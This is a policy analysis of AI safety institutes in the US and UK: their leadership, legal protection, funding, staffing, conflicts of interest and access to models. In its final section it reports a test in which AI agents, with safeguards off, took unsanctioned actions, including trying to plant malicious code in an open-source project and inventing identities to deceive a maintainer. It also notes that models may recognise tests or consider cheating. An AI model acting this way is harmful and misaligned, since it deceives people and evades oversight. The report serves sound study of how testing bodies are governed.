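Arvind Raman then became acting head. He had been director of NIST only since June 30 and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). The department told Axios that it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November 8, according to ABC News. The department is not obliged to hurry, because the federal law that limits how long an acting official may serve covers only posts that need Senate confirmation, and the post of centre director does not.

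As a Senate-confirmed agency head, Raman has the advantage of outranking anyone the department could hire to run the centre alone, but he also has to run the rest of NIST. A part-time head is badly placed to recruit specialists or plan next year's testing, and an acting head can lose the job without anyone having to announce a dismissal.

In October the White House took a larger role. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The report described earlier, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, appeared eight days later. According to the report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre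 six months before that, which would have been at about the time Burns left.

Clayton's appointment is public, and the White House has confirmed that the Super Intelligence Force exists. The planned move is less certain. Reuters relayed it from The Information, which cited one White House official for the plan and one senior Commerce official for Lutnick's invitation. Neither the White House nor the department could be reached for comment at the time. ABC News's November account of informal reporting to a White House office came from two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect staff still at the centre. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

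The Information's sources were serving officials with a reason to make the change sound sensible, while ABC's had left government and seem to have been more worried. Both groups described authority moving from the Commerce Department to the White House, so it probably did. Neither story describes a White House official ordering, stopping or rewriting a particular test.

### The case for moving closer to the White House

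The White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. There is some support for this in Transformer's report that the centre played only a peripheral part in the government's 2026 decisions on export controls for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but their results apparently had little influence. The outcome depended more on people the President listens to, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff.

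A centre's independence does little good if nobody consults it. If its leaders worked beside the officials making a decision, they could at least explain a test result to them first. Congress would have to approve most of the extra money that supporters of the move hope for.

Officials could tamper with findings, as critics fear, without ordering anyone to change a number. Suppose the White House has publicly backed a company's model and the centre then finds that the model helps people to build weapons. The official who manages the centre may also have to defend that endorsement, and could make requests that each look reasonable by themselves, such as for another round of tests or for a private briefing in place of a report.

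The coordination argument supports giving the centre a direct route to the White House, but it doesn't show that the White House has to manage the centre. H.R. 9363 would provide such a route while keeping the centre inside NIST. Taking part in the White House's discussions of AI policy should give the centre most of the gain in influence without most of the danger, which comes from letting the other participants decide whether the director keeps the job.

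### The British posts

The UK institute has been close to the Prime Minister from the start, as its leaders' careers show. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the original taskforce in June 2023 and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Oliver Ilott, who directed the institute in its early years, had worked in the Prime Minister's private office. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer lists his background among the institute's close links to government.

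These appointments did not bring the upheaval seen in Washington. Civil service law helps a little, because it generally requires departments to hire officials on merit after open competition, and ministers do not normally dismiss officials themselves. But a department can move the institute's director to another job, and no statute gives the director a fixed term. The British arrangement has depended mostly on ministers wanting the institute to succeed.

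Jade Leung worked both at the institute and as the Prime Minister's adviser, which shows how close the institute and the government can be. She gave up both jobs in September 2026 for personal reasons. In a statement published by the Cabinet Office, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government wants data centres built quickly. So she had helped lead both the testing of AI systems and the promotion of the industry that makes them.

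Leung is now vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Cabinet Office's AI Taskforce. She also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her new double post in the institute and government is a milder case than her previous one, because she no longer runs the technical work or advises the Prime Minister full time.

The taskforce gains an adviser who knows what the tests have found and can object before ministers announce a plan. Written reports rarely have that effect because they arrive after people have made up their minds. The institute, in turn, learns early which systems the government intends to use, so it can prepare tests for them.

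The drawback is that the vice-chair may come to share responsibility for plans that the institute's findings could undermine. If the taskforce recommends a company's model for public services, and the institute later finds that the model's safeguards are easy to break, Leung would be connected to both the recommendation and the finding. She might handle this well, but outsiders couldn't check. Companies might also wonder whether what they tell testers in confidence could reach officials who negotiate deals with their competitors.

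The Cabinet Office did not say in its announcement whether the vice-chair has any authority over tests or reports. A short published rule would remove much of the problem by letting her advise both bodies but keeping her out of decisions about which models the institute tests and what it reports about them. The rule would have almost no drawbacks, and the taskforce would keep her advice.

### Why the transport safety board left its department

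The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent them. Like an AI safety institute, it cannot order anyone to follow its advice. It opened in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety. The board was supposed to reach its own conclusions but relied on the department for money and administrative support.

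The board's job was to say when a regulator had fallen short, but the regulator, the FAA, was part of the same department. The DC-10 airliner showed why this was awkward. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off one in flight, and the crew landed it. The board recommended changes to the door, but the FAA left them to a voluntary arrangement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 a door of the same type failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

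Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act in 1974, and the board left the department the following April. The act's stated reason was that the board's conclusions might be critical of other agencies or their officials, and that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from all of them. Congress gave the board five members, with no more than three from the same party, and let the President remove them only for cause. The board also had to send its budget requests to Congress and the President at the same time, so that the White House could not cut them before Congress saw them.

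This reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI safety institutes, because both the Commerce Department and the Cabinet Office promote the use of AI. An institute inside either may have to report that its own department is promoting or buying something dangerous.

The five members of the US National Transportation Safety Board vote on major accident reports and let staff issue the findings on most small accidents. American civil aviation has more than a thousand accidents a year, too many for the members to debate, and this arrangement has let the board grow without losing control of its conclusions. An AI safety institute could divide its work in a similar way, with a board that protects the director and settles disputed findings while staff run the routine tests.

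### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

A fixed term without removal protection did not keep the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in office in 2025. On August 1, the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged.

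The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer in January 2024, so her four-year term had more than two years left. But the law qualifies that term with the words "unless sooner removed" and does not require the President to prove any grounds for removal. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job during his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The commissioner does not collect the data and sees the monthly figures only when staff have nearly finished them.

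In early September the bureau reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and revised its June figure to a net loss. Replacing the head had not changed the numbers, at least in the short run, because a large permanent staff produced them using published methods and on a published schedule.

An AI safety institute has much less of this protection. Its teams are small and often have to design tests for new kinds of models, so a compliant director would have more chances to influence a result. Standard methods would reduce those chances and let the institute test more models, but they can't cover everything because a fixed test soon falls behind the technology.

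### Staggered terms and Senate confirmation

A staggered board has members whose terms end in different years, so a new government inherits most of its predecessor's appointees. One example is the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, a major American research funder. The board has 24 members with six-year terms, and the President appoints a third of them every two years, according to NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat*.

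On Friday, April 24, 2026, the White House removed every member of the National Science Foundation's board at once. *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that the White House gave no reason until the following Monday and that the foundation then had no board, director or deputy director. Some members had only about two weeks left to serve. Staggered terms spread out the vacancies that arise when terms end, but they don't protect members whom a President may dismiss early.

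Senate confirmation is similarly limited, because it gives legislators a say in appointments but very little in dismissals. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) notes that Susan Monarez, a confirmed director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lost her post after less than a month, following reported disagreements with the health secretary over vaccines and scientific independence.

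### Trump v. Slaughter

For 91 years, American lawmakers could make the heads of some agencies removable only for cause. They relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Five commissioners with seven-year terms run the FTC. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

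Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed that result in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three, and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so he must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. The majority considered the FTC to be exercising executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

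Roberts also made the practical argument that agencies free of the President tend to become more dependent on Congress, and that voters find it harder to know whom to blame. This is a serious objection to a protected regulator, which can fine people who have no way to vote it out. It is a weaker objection to a testing body that only publishes measurements, because such a body punishes nobody, and voters can judge a President's AI policy better if the President does not control the measurements.

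In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed to a history of independent agencies going back to 1887 and predicted chaos in the lower courts. Some of that uncertainty is already visible. On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in her job while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets that decision as upholding removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI safety institute founded in 2023 has no comparable history.

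An institute might instead argue that it has no executive power. The majority opinion says that not every office Congress creates has such power, and it mentions powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to make laws. An institute that tests models with their developers' consent and publishes the results could fit that description. But a court might well say that a unit of the Commerce Department does not, whatever its tasks. The argument would be stronger for a separate body that reported mainly to Congress.

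Even the transport safety board's members may no longer be protected from dismissal. The board investigates and informs, but it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, which looks more like the FTC's work. Trump had already dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

American legislators therefore face a trade-off between giving the centre more power and protecting its director from dismissal. According to Transformer, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have the centre license the organisations that audit AI models. Licensing might make companies take the centre more seriously, but deciding who may hold a licence is probably an executive power, so it would weaken any legal case for protecting the director.

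Congress could also try to protect the centre's director as an "inferior officer", one who works under a superior other than the President. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the removal of some such officers when a department head appoints them, and that *Slaughter* did not explicitly address them. The Commerce Secretary would then need a reason to dismiss the director, though the President could still replace the Secretary with someone willing to find one.

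The research service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, as the transport safety board's law does, or more than a bare majority of votes, so that one party cannot act alone. It warns that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. An institute with a few days to test a model before launch could not wait for a vote on each test. These rules would be safer for rare decisions, such as withdrawing a published finding.

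A duty to give notice and reasons is lighter still, but the government may ignore it. US law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who looks for waste and misconduct inside a department. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without doing so. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

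### What Britain could do instead

*Slaughter* does not constrain British legislators, who already have a model for protecting an official whose forecasts can embarrass a government. The Office for Budget Responsibility, set up in 2010, judges whether the Treasury's plans are financially sound. The Chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. A 2011 act also gives the office "complete discretion" in how it performs its main duty, subject to some conditions.

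A similar act for the UK institute could let the Commons technology committee veto the appointment or dismissal of the director. Ministers would still need a way to stop a test that endangered a secret operation, but the act could require them to give that order in writing and to tell a parliamentary committee with security clearance. The top official in a British government department can already insist on a written order from the minister when they object to a spending decision, and the department normally publishes the order.

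A protected director may turn out to be bad at the job, but the budget office's experience is fairly reassuring. In November 2025 it accidentally published its forecast online before the Chancellor delivered the Budget, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within days.

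## Budget, pay and hiring

Even if ministers cannot dismiss the director of an AI safety institute, the government usually controls the institute's money and staff. The institute could draw on six main sources of income. Each makes it depend on whoever provides the money, and several do not grow with the number of models.

| Source | Who can cut it | Does income rise with workload? |
|---|---|---|
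| Yearly appropriation | The legislature, every year | No |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry or host department | No |
| Fees per test | Developers, unless the law makes them submit models | Yes, for tests that developers pay for |
| Levy on developers | Whoever sets the rate | Yes, if the law ties the total to costs |
| Contracts | Customers | Yes, for work that customers want |
| Endowment | Nobody, if the gift is irrevocable | No |

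The US centre depends on yearly appropriations, and the UK institute has a multi-year settlement.

### Yearly appropriations in the United States

The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre had received the same sum in each of the two previous fiscal years. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, congressional negotiators gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI in fiscal 2026 but only "up to" $10 million of it for the centre, so NIST could spend less on the centre without defying Congress.

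Congress also tends to pass budgets late. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but the government was still running on stopgap funding that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually hold programmes at the previous year's level and forbid new ones, so the centre can't hire people in anticipation of a budget increase. A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows NIST preparing its fiscal 2028 request in the summer of 2026, more than a year before that money could arrive and too early to know how many models will need testing.

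The administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to the same NIST slides, while cutting funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The extra money has a political purpose, as the slides list faster innovation and American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" before testing. Growth on those terms would give the centre a greater stake in how American products are seen abroad.

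Members of Congress have discussed larger sums. H.R. 9363, the bill to write the centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought the figure should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The broader House AI bill would provide $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

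Congress has not yet funded any of this. An authorisation only permits spending, and a separate appropriations law has to provide the money. H.R. 9363 also authorises six years of spending for a section that would expire after five.

OpenAI has joined the calls for a bigger budget for the centre, according to ABC News. The company may well be sincere, since a competent government tester could spare it worse regulation. But if the centre got the increase, it would be partly thanks to the support of a company whose models it tests.

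### The British multi-year settlement

The UK institute has much more money and knows roughly how much it will get until 2030. Ministers gave it £240 million in the June 2025 spending review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes this as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to spread the use of AI. The institute, whose job is to look for faults in AI, therefore gets 12 percent of a budget for promoting it.

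The institute's funding looks less generous year by year than in total. DSIT (2025), the department that then hosted the institute, allocated it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years "to maintain current operations", a 9 percent cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £54 million in 2025/26 prices, 18 percent less than the institute's 2025/26 allocation. Over the same period, the budget of ARIA, a research funder, rises from £184 million to £400 million, and the department said it would look for chances to give ARIA more.

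A settlement of this kind helps with planning because the institute can sign a two-year employment contract or reserve computing power without waiting for an annual vote. But the department called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from programmes that underspent or failed to deliver. The department ceased to exist nine months later, and the Cabinet Office now has to decide whether to honour its plans.

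The Civil Service's 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, gave the institute's size as about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Spread across 200 staff, £66 million is £330,000 a head, which has to cover computing and research grants as well as pay. At the same cost per head, the US centre's $10 million would support about 25 people and Obernolte's $100 million about 250. These figures are rough because American salaries are higher and the British institute gets some computing power from a separate programme.

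### Fees per test

Charging developers a fee for each test ties an institute's income to its workload most directly, but it works only if developers have to submit their models. Under a voluntary agreement, a fee gives a company one more reason to refuse, and an institute that relied on fees would hesitate to upset a major customer. Fees also can't fund tests that developers didn't request, such as the US centre's evaluations of Chinese models.

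American agencies normally have to hand any money they receive to the Treasury, but Congress often makes exceptions. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would let another Commerce Department agency keep $12 million in fees. NIST, which hosts the centre, already charges customers to calibrate their instruments.

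The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the longest experience of charging an industry for safety reviews. In the 1980s a new drug often waited more than two years for a decision because the agency had too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for each application, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The Government Accountability Office found in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The review staff roughly doubled in just over a decade. By fiscal 2026 the fee for a full application was about $4.7 million.

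The extra staff probably shortened drug approval times. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and colleagues, 2003) found that approval times depended on the number of reviewers and that the source of their funding had no separate effect. Taxpayers' money would have worked just as well, but Congress had not provided it.

Critics say the fees made the FDA dependent on the industry it regulates. Fees now cover about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs, and every five years the agency negotiates the terms with drug companies before Congress renews the law. The companies wanted quick decisions on new products, and until 2002 the FDA could spend almost none of the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. Deadlines for decisions may also have contributed to safety problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs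 approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data.

Two protections in the US law on drug review fees would be worth copying for an institute that charges AI developers fees. A company pays the fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, and the FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps taxpayer funding above a minimum. However, the FDA collects fees from many drug companies, whereas an institute would depend on the few companies that build frontier models. If five developers paid equal shares of the institute's fees, a dispute that led one of them to stop paying would cost it a fifth of that income.

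An agency that charges fees still depends on the legislature. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee, because Congress had not yet approved that year's fee collections.

### A levy on developers

A levy is a compulsory charge on every company of a certain kind, whether or not the institute tests its models that year. Developers therefore can't save money by avoiding a test, and they aren't paying for a particular result.

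The European Commission charges the largest online platforms a levy to fund their supervision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. Each year it estimates the cost of supervising them and divides it among them, largely by number of users. The total therefore rises with the amount of work, and an AI safety institute needs funding that does the same.

The European levy is capped at 0.05 percent of a platform's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Under the same rule, a developer that spent all its revenue on computing power might escape an AI levy. Revenue or the amount of computing used in training would be a better basis for an AI levy.

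A levy also needs careful drafting because companies may challenge it in court. Meta and TikTok challenged the European levy, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set out its method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the charges in place temporarily so that the Commission could correct the error.

Both the British and American bodies would need legislation to impose a levy. The same law should specify who sets the rate, because a levy that a minister can lower every year is little safer than an appropriation.

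### Contract income and the Fraunhofer institutes

Germany's Fraunhofer Society does applied research for industry in more than 70 institutes. Federal and state governments provide roughly 30 percent of its research budget as base funding, and the institutes earn the rest from company contracts and public projects they compete for. Since the 1970s, the society has tied part of each institute's base funding to what that institute earns. The formula has rewarded industrial income most when it makes up between about a quarter and a little over half of an institute's budget, which discourages both idleness and total reliance on companies.

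Under this model, Fraunhofer has grown from a handful of people in 1949 to more than 30,000 employees today. But its customers mostly want better products and factories. Few companies will pay to learn that a product they are about to launch is dangerous, and fewer still will pay a laboratory to publish that finding.

An AI safety institute can more safely sell tests to organisations that buy AI than to those that develop it. Banks, hospitals and defence ministries want to know a model's faults before relying on it. A rule could bar developers from commissioning tests of their own models. Even work for buyers takes specialists away from tests that matter to the public but have no customer, and base funding would have to pay for those.

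### What an endowment would cost

An endowment is a sum that its owner invests permanently, spending only part of the value each year. If an institute spends 4 percent a year, a common rate for universities and foundations, the endowment has to be 25 times the annual budget:

- $10 million a year, the US centre's present budget, needs $250 million.
- $80 million a year, roughly the British institute's budget, needs $2 billion.
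- $100 million a year, Obernolte's figure, needs $2.5 billion.

These sums are large but not absurd. In 1998 the British government set up Nesta, an innovation body, with £250 million from the National Lottery. Nesta left the public sector in 2012 to become a charity. A 4 percent annual draw on £250 million yields £10 million, a sixth of the UK institute's current annual funding.

The main weakness of an endowment is that its income does not grow with the institute's workload. If investments return 7 percent a year and prices rise by 3 percent, the institute can spend 4 percent of the fund each year and afford the same staff and computers indefinitely. But if its workload grew by 20 percent a year, it would need about two and a half times as much money after five years, and would have to ask someone else for the extra. The trustees would also have to avoid shares in the companies whose models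 the institute tests, which rules out most ordinary index funds because they hold a lot of Microsoft and Alphabet.

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a freestanding, endowed AI research institution with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, the Washington think tank that published the proposal in March 2026. With an annual payout of 4 percent, the institution would need a $300 million endowment. The gift would be irrevocable so that no funder could use it to steer the research, and the institution would be located well away from any seat of government.

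Wallsten rejects the other sources of funding for reasons that also apply to AI safety institutes. Government bodies are politically fragile, and industry-funded ones drift towards findings that everyone can accept. Relying on a single philanthropist is no safer than relying on a single ministry, even if the donor means well. University centres can close even when they have money, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did in 2024.

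But the proposal would fund research on governance, not a testing body. Its scholars would study questions such as whether companies keep their safety promises, and Wallsten says they would not need access to proprietary models. Working without that access makes the institution cheap and independent. A body that tests models needs computing power and the developers' cooperation, and an endowment cannot guarantee that cooperation.

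Wallsten also notes that founders shape an institution through its first board and its mandate. A government that endowed an institute but kept the power to appoint its trustees would still control it. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration removed most of the board of the US Institute of Peace, a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 1984, and the new leadership handed the institute's headquarters to the government. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

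A small endowment might be worth having alongside public money. An institute could draw $2 million a year from $50 million, enough to keep a few senior researchers and finish a report that ministers had stopped funding.

### Public pay and the exemptions from it

Most of an institute's growth depends on hiring people whom AI companies also want. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the civil service. Leading American laboratories were offering many researchers $300,000 to $500,000 at the time, plus shares. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

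British civil service law normally requires open competition for jobs, which takes time. The UK institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, that AI companies often get a candidate from application to first day in a week. The Commission responded with "class approvals", according to its report *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A class approval lets a department fill several posts of a defined type without open competition and without asking permission each time. In return, the institute put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported on whom it hired. The Commission began with a small number of posts and allowed more as the reports came in.

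The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of the highest-paid recruits. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute appointed this way between April and October 2025, including its heads of testing and alignment (research on making AI do what its makers intend). Several are engineers without a management title, although Pay Band 2 is the civil service's level for directors. For comparison, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director of AI innovation in July 2026 (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*).

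The arrangement seems to have worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay, and it has more than 100 technical staff. The exemption is also a decent model for independence, because a regulator outside the department approves it and the public can see how the institute used it.

The American exemption would be much smaller. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts for the centre outside the normal rules on appointments and pay. They could earn up to the Vice President's salary, which is a little under $300,000, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the 15-person cap, then withdrew it because he did not know what the right number was.

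Fifteen experts could do good work on one or two kinds of risk, but they could not cover biology, cyberattacks and loss of control in enough depth. The centre would have to fill every other post at normal federal pay rates. With a budget of $100 million, the cap of fifteen would soon limit the centre more than its funding would. Congress could instead set the cap as a share of the payroll, so that it grows with the centre.

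### Secondments, clearances and turnover

All 15 British appointments last 24 months, so they will run out within a few months of each other in 2027. The institute will then have to get new approvals, hold open competitions or let people go. Staff who want a renewal also have a reason to avoid displeasing the department that decides on it.

Kratsios favours something similar for the US centre, where he wants talented people to serve "tours of duty". Short stays suit researchers who would never choose a career in government, and they bring in fresh knowledge of how companies build their models. But they also require constant recruitment. An institute with 100 technical staff on two-year terms has to replace 50 a year to stay the same size. People who leave also take with them the small tricks that make a test work, unless somebody has written them down.

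An institute can also borrow staff through secondment, where the home employer keeps their job open and often continues to pay them. The main American scheme covers universities, other levels of government and some non-profit bodies, but not AI companies. Britain is less restrictive, and private law firms have lent lawyers to the Competition and Markets Authority, which investigates the kinds of companies those firms advise. An AI safety institute would be unwise to borrow testers from developers on these terms, because a secondee who expects to return in six months is in effect still the developer's employee.

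According to congress.wiki's summary, a Senate bill would tighten the rules for outsiders on temporary fellowships by adding research-security requirements and audits. It would also extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035.

Security clearance further limits whom an institute can hire. The highest levels can take many months to obtain and are difficult for foreign nationals to get, and foreign nationals make up a large part of the AI workforce. If clearance takes six months, a specialist on a two-year appointment can do secret work for at most 18 months. An institute can lose less time by starting new staff on unclassified tests and reserving clearance for those who need it.

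The US centre has also lost staff, as ABC News reported in November 2026. A higher pay ceiling will not help much if recruits expect the centre's leadership or purpose to change again within months.

### Conflicts of interest

Many people who can test a frontier model learned how at a company that builds one. The UK institute, AISI, lists a research director from Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, once led the governance team at OpenAI. An institute that refused to hire such people would have to learn about frontier models from the outside. One that hires them can limit conflicts of interest in three ways, each with a drawback.

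Recusal means that a tester does not work on matters involving a former employer. US ethics rules generally require it for a year. It deters few recruits, but it reduces the staff available for each test. If a team of six has two people each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, strict recusal leaves four people to test any one of these companies' models.

Recusal also fails to deal with shares. A tester who still owns shares in Anthropic has an interest in how OpenAI's models perform, because a rival's bad result may raise the shares' value. The remedy is to sell the shares. When Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the UK institute, took over the original taskforce, the British government said he would give up his personal holdings in companies building large AI models.

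Divestment rules deter senior recruits the most, because they tend to have the most to sell. An early employee's shares may be worth more than a lifetime of government pay. If the company is private, employees can often sell only when it lets them, and leaving may mean forfeiting unvested shares. American tax law lets officials postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules make them sell, provided they reinvest in permitted assets such as diversified funds. A British institute could ask for the same treatment for its staff.

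A tester's next job may influence their work more than their last one. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015) found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show off their skill.

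Testing a model is probably closer to examining a patent than to practicing enforcement law. An enforcement lawyer shows skill by winning in public, while few people would notice if a tester stopped looking for a dangerous capability a day early. But a tester can also impress a future employer by finding a flaw that the company's own staff missed, so the prospect of a company job can encourage thorough testing as well as leniency.

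Governments usually use waiting periods to manage officials' moves to new jobs. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can delay or restrict the jobs that officials take after leaving, and the Civil Service Commission handles applications from senior civil servants. In August 2026 it began to publish how long its decisions take, which helps recruits understand what leaving will involve. American law mostly restricts what former officials may do in a new job, especially contacting the government on behalf of their employer. This affects lobbyists but has little effect on an engineer who joins a laboratory to build models.

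A temporary ban on taking a job at an AI company would affect engineers, but paying them while they wait would be expensive. If 50 technical staff leave each year and half go to AI companies, paying those 25 people for six months costs 12.5 annual salaries, an eighth of the annual pay bill for 100 technical staff. An unpaid wait would save that money but deter applicants, most of whom can get a job without such a condition.

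It would therefore make sense to limit waiting periods to the director and the few people who approve results, and to require everyone who works on a test to divest. For other staff, a colleague with no ties to the developer could check the test logs and repeat a sample of the tasks. This check would not deter good candidates, and would also catch honest mistakes.

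## Access to models and who can withhold it

An institute with plenty of money and a director whose job is secure still depends on AI companies for the models it tests. The companies decide which version testers get, how heavily they can use it and how long before launch they get it. In 2026 the US government began to influence those decisions too.

### What testers need

The table lists the main kinds of access. A developer can grant some kinds and refuse others, so a company that says it has "shared" a model may have given very little access.

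| Access | What it lets testers find out | What they lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, from before training ends | Whether a dangerous ability is emerging | The chance to warn the developer while changes are cheap |
| Version with safeguards off | What the model itself can do | An estimate of the harm if someone breaks the safeguards or steals the model |
| Version planned for release | How easily users can get round the safeguards | Warning of weak safeguards |
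| Enough queries | How often rare behaviour occurs | Most of the rare behaviour |
| Internal documents and staff | How the developer trained, tested and used the model | Facts that nobody can learn from using the model |
| Time before release | Faults that need long or repeated tests | The chance to get faults fixed before the public is exposed |

Many safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and block risky ones. A test of hacking skill run with classifiers on partly measures the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1 is for vetted organisations. Testers who had only Fable 5.1 could see what ordinary customers can do with it, but not what the model would do for someone who got past the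 safeguards.

In July 2026 the UK institute tested agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and let the agents use the internet. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The tests show what the models might do with fewer restraints, but they are weak evidence of everyday risk because customers don't normally use models in this way.

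The same numbers show why testers need many queries. About 8 percent of the runs contained an unsanctioned action. If every run carried that risk, testers limited to five runs would have a 65 percent chance of seeing none, compared with about 8 percent for testers with 30 runs. The calculation is rough because it pools two models, but it means that a company can hide rare behaviour, even unintentionally, by capping usage.

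METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had ten business days to use the model and could read its reasoning, the working it writes out before answering. This sometimes shows that a model has recognised a test or considered cheating. Company documents are harder to check, and testers who rely on a developer's own scores inherit any faults in the developer's tests.

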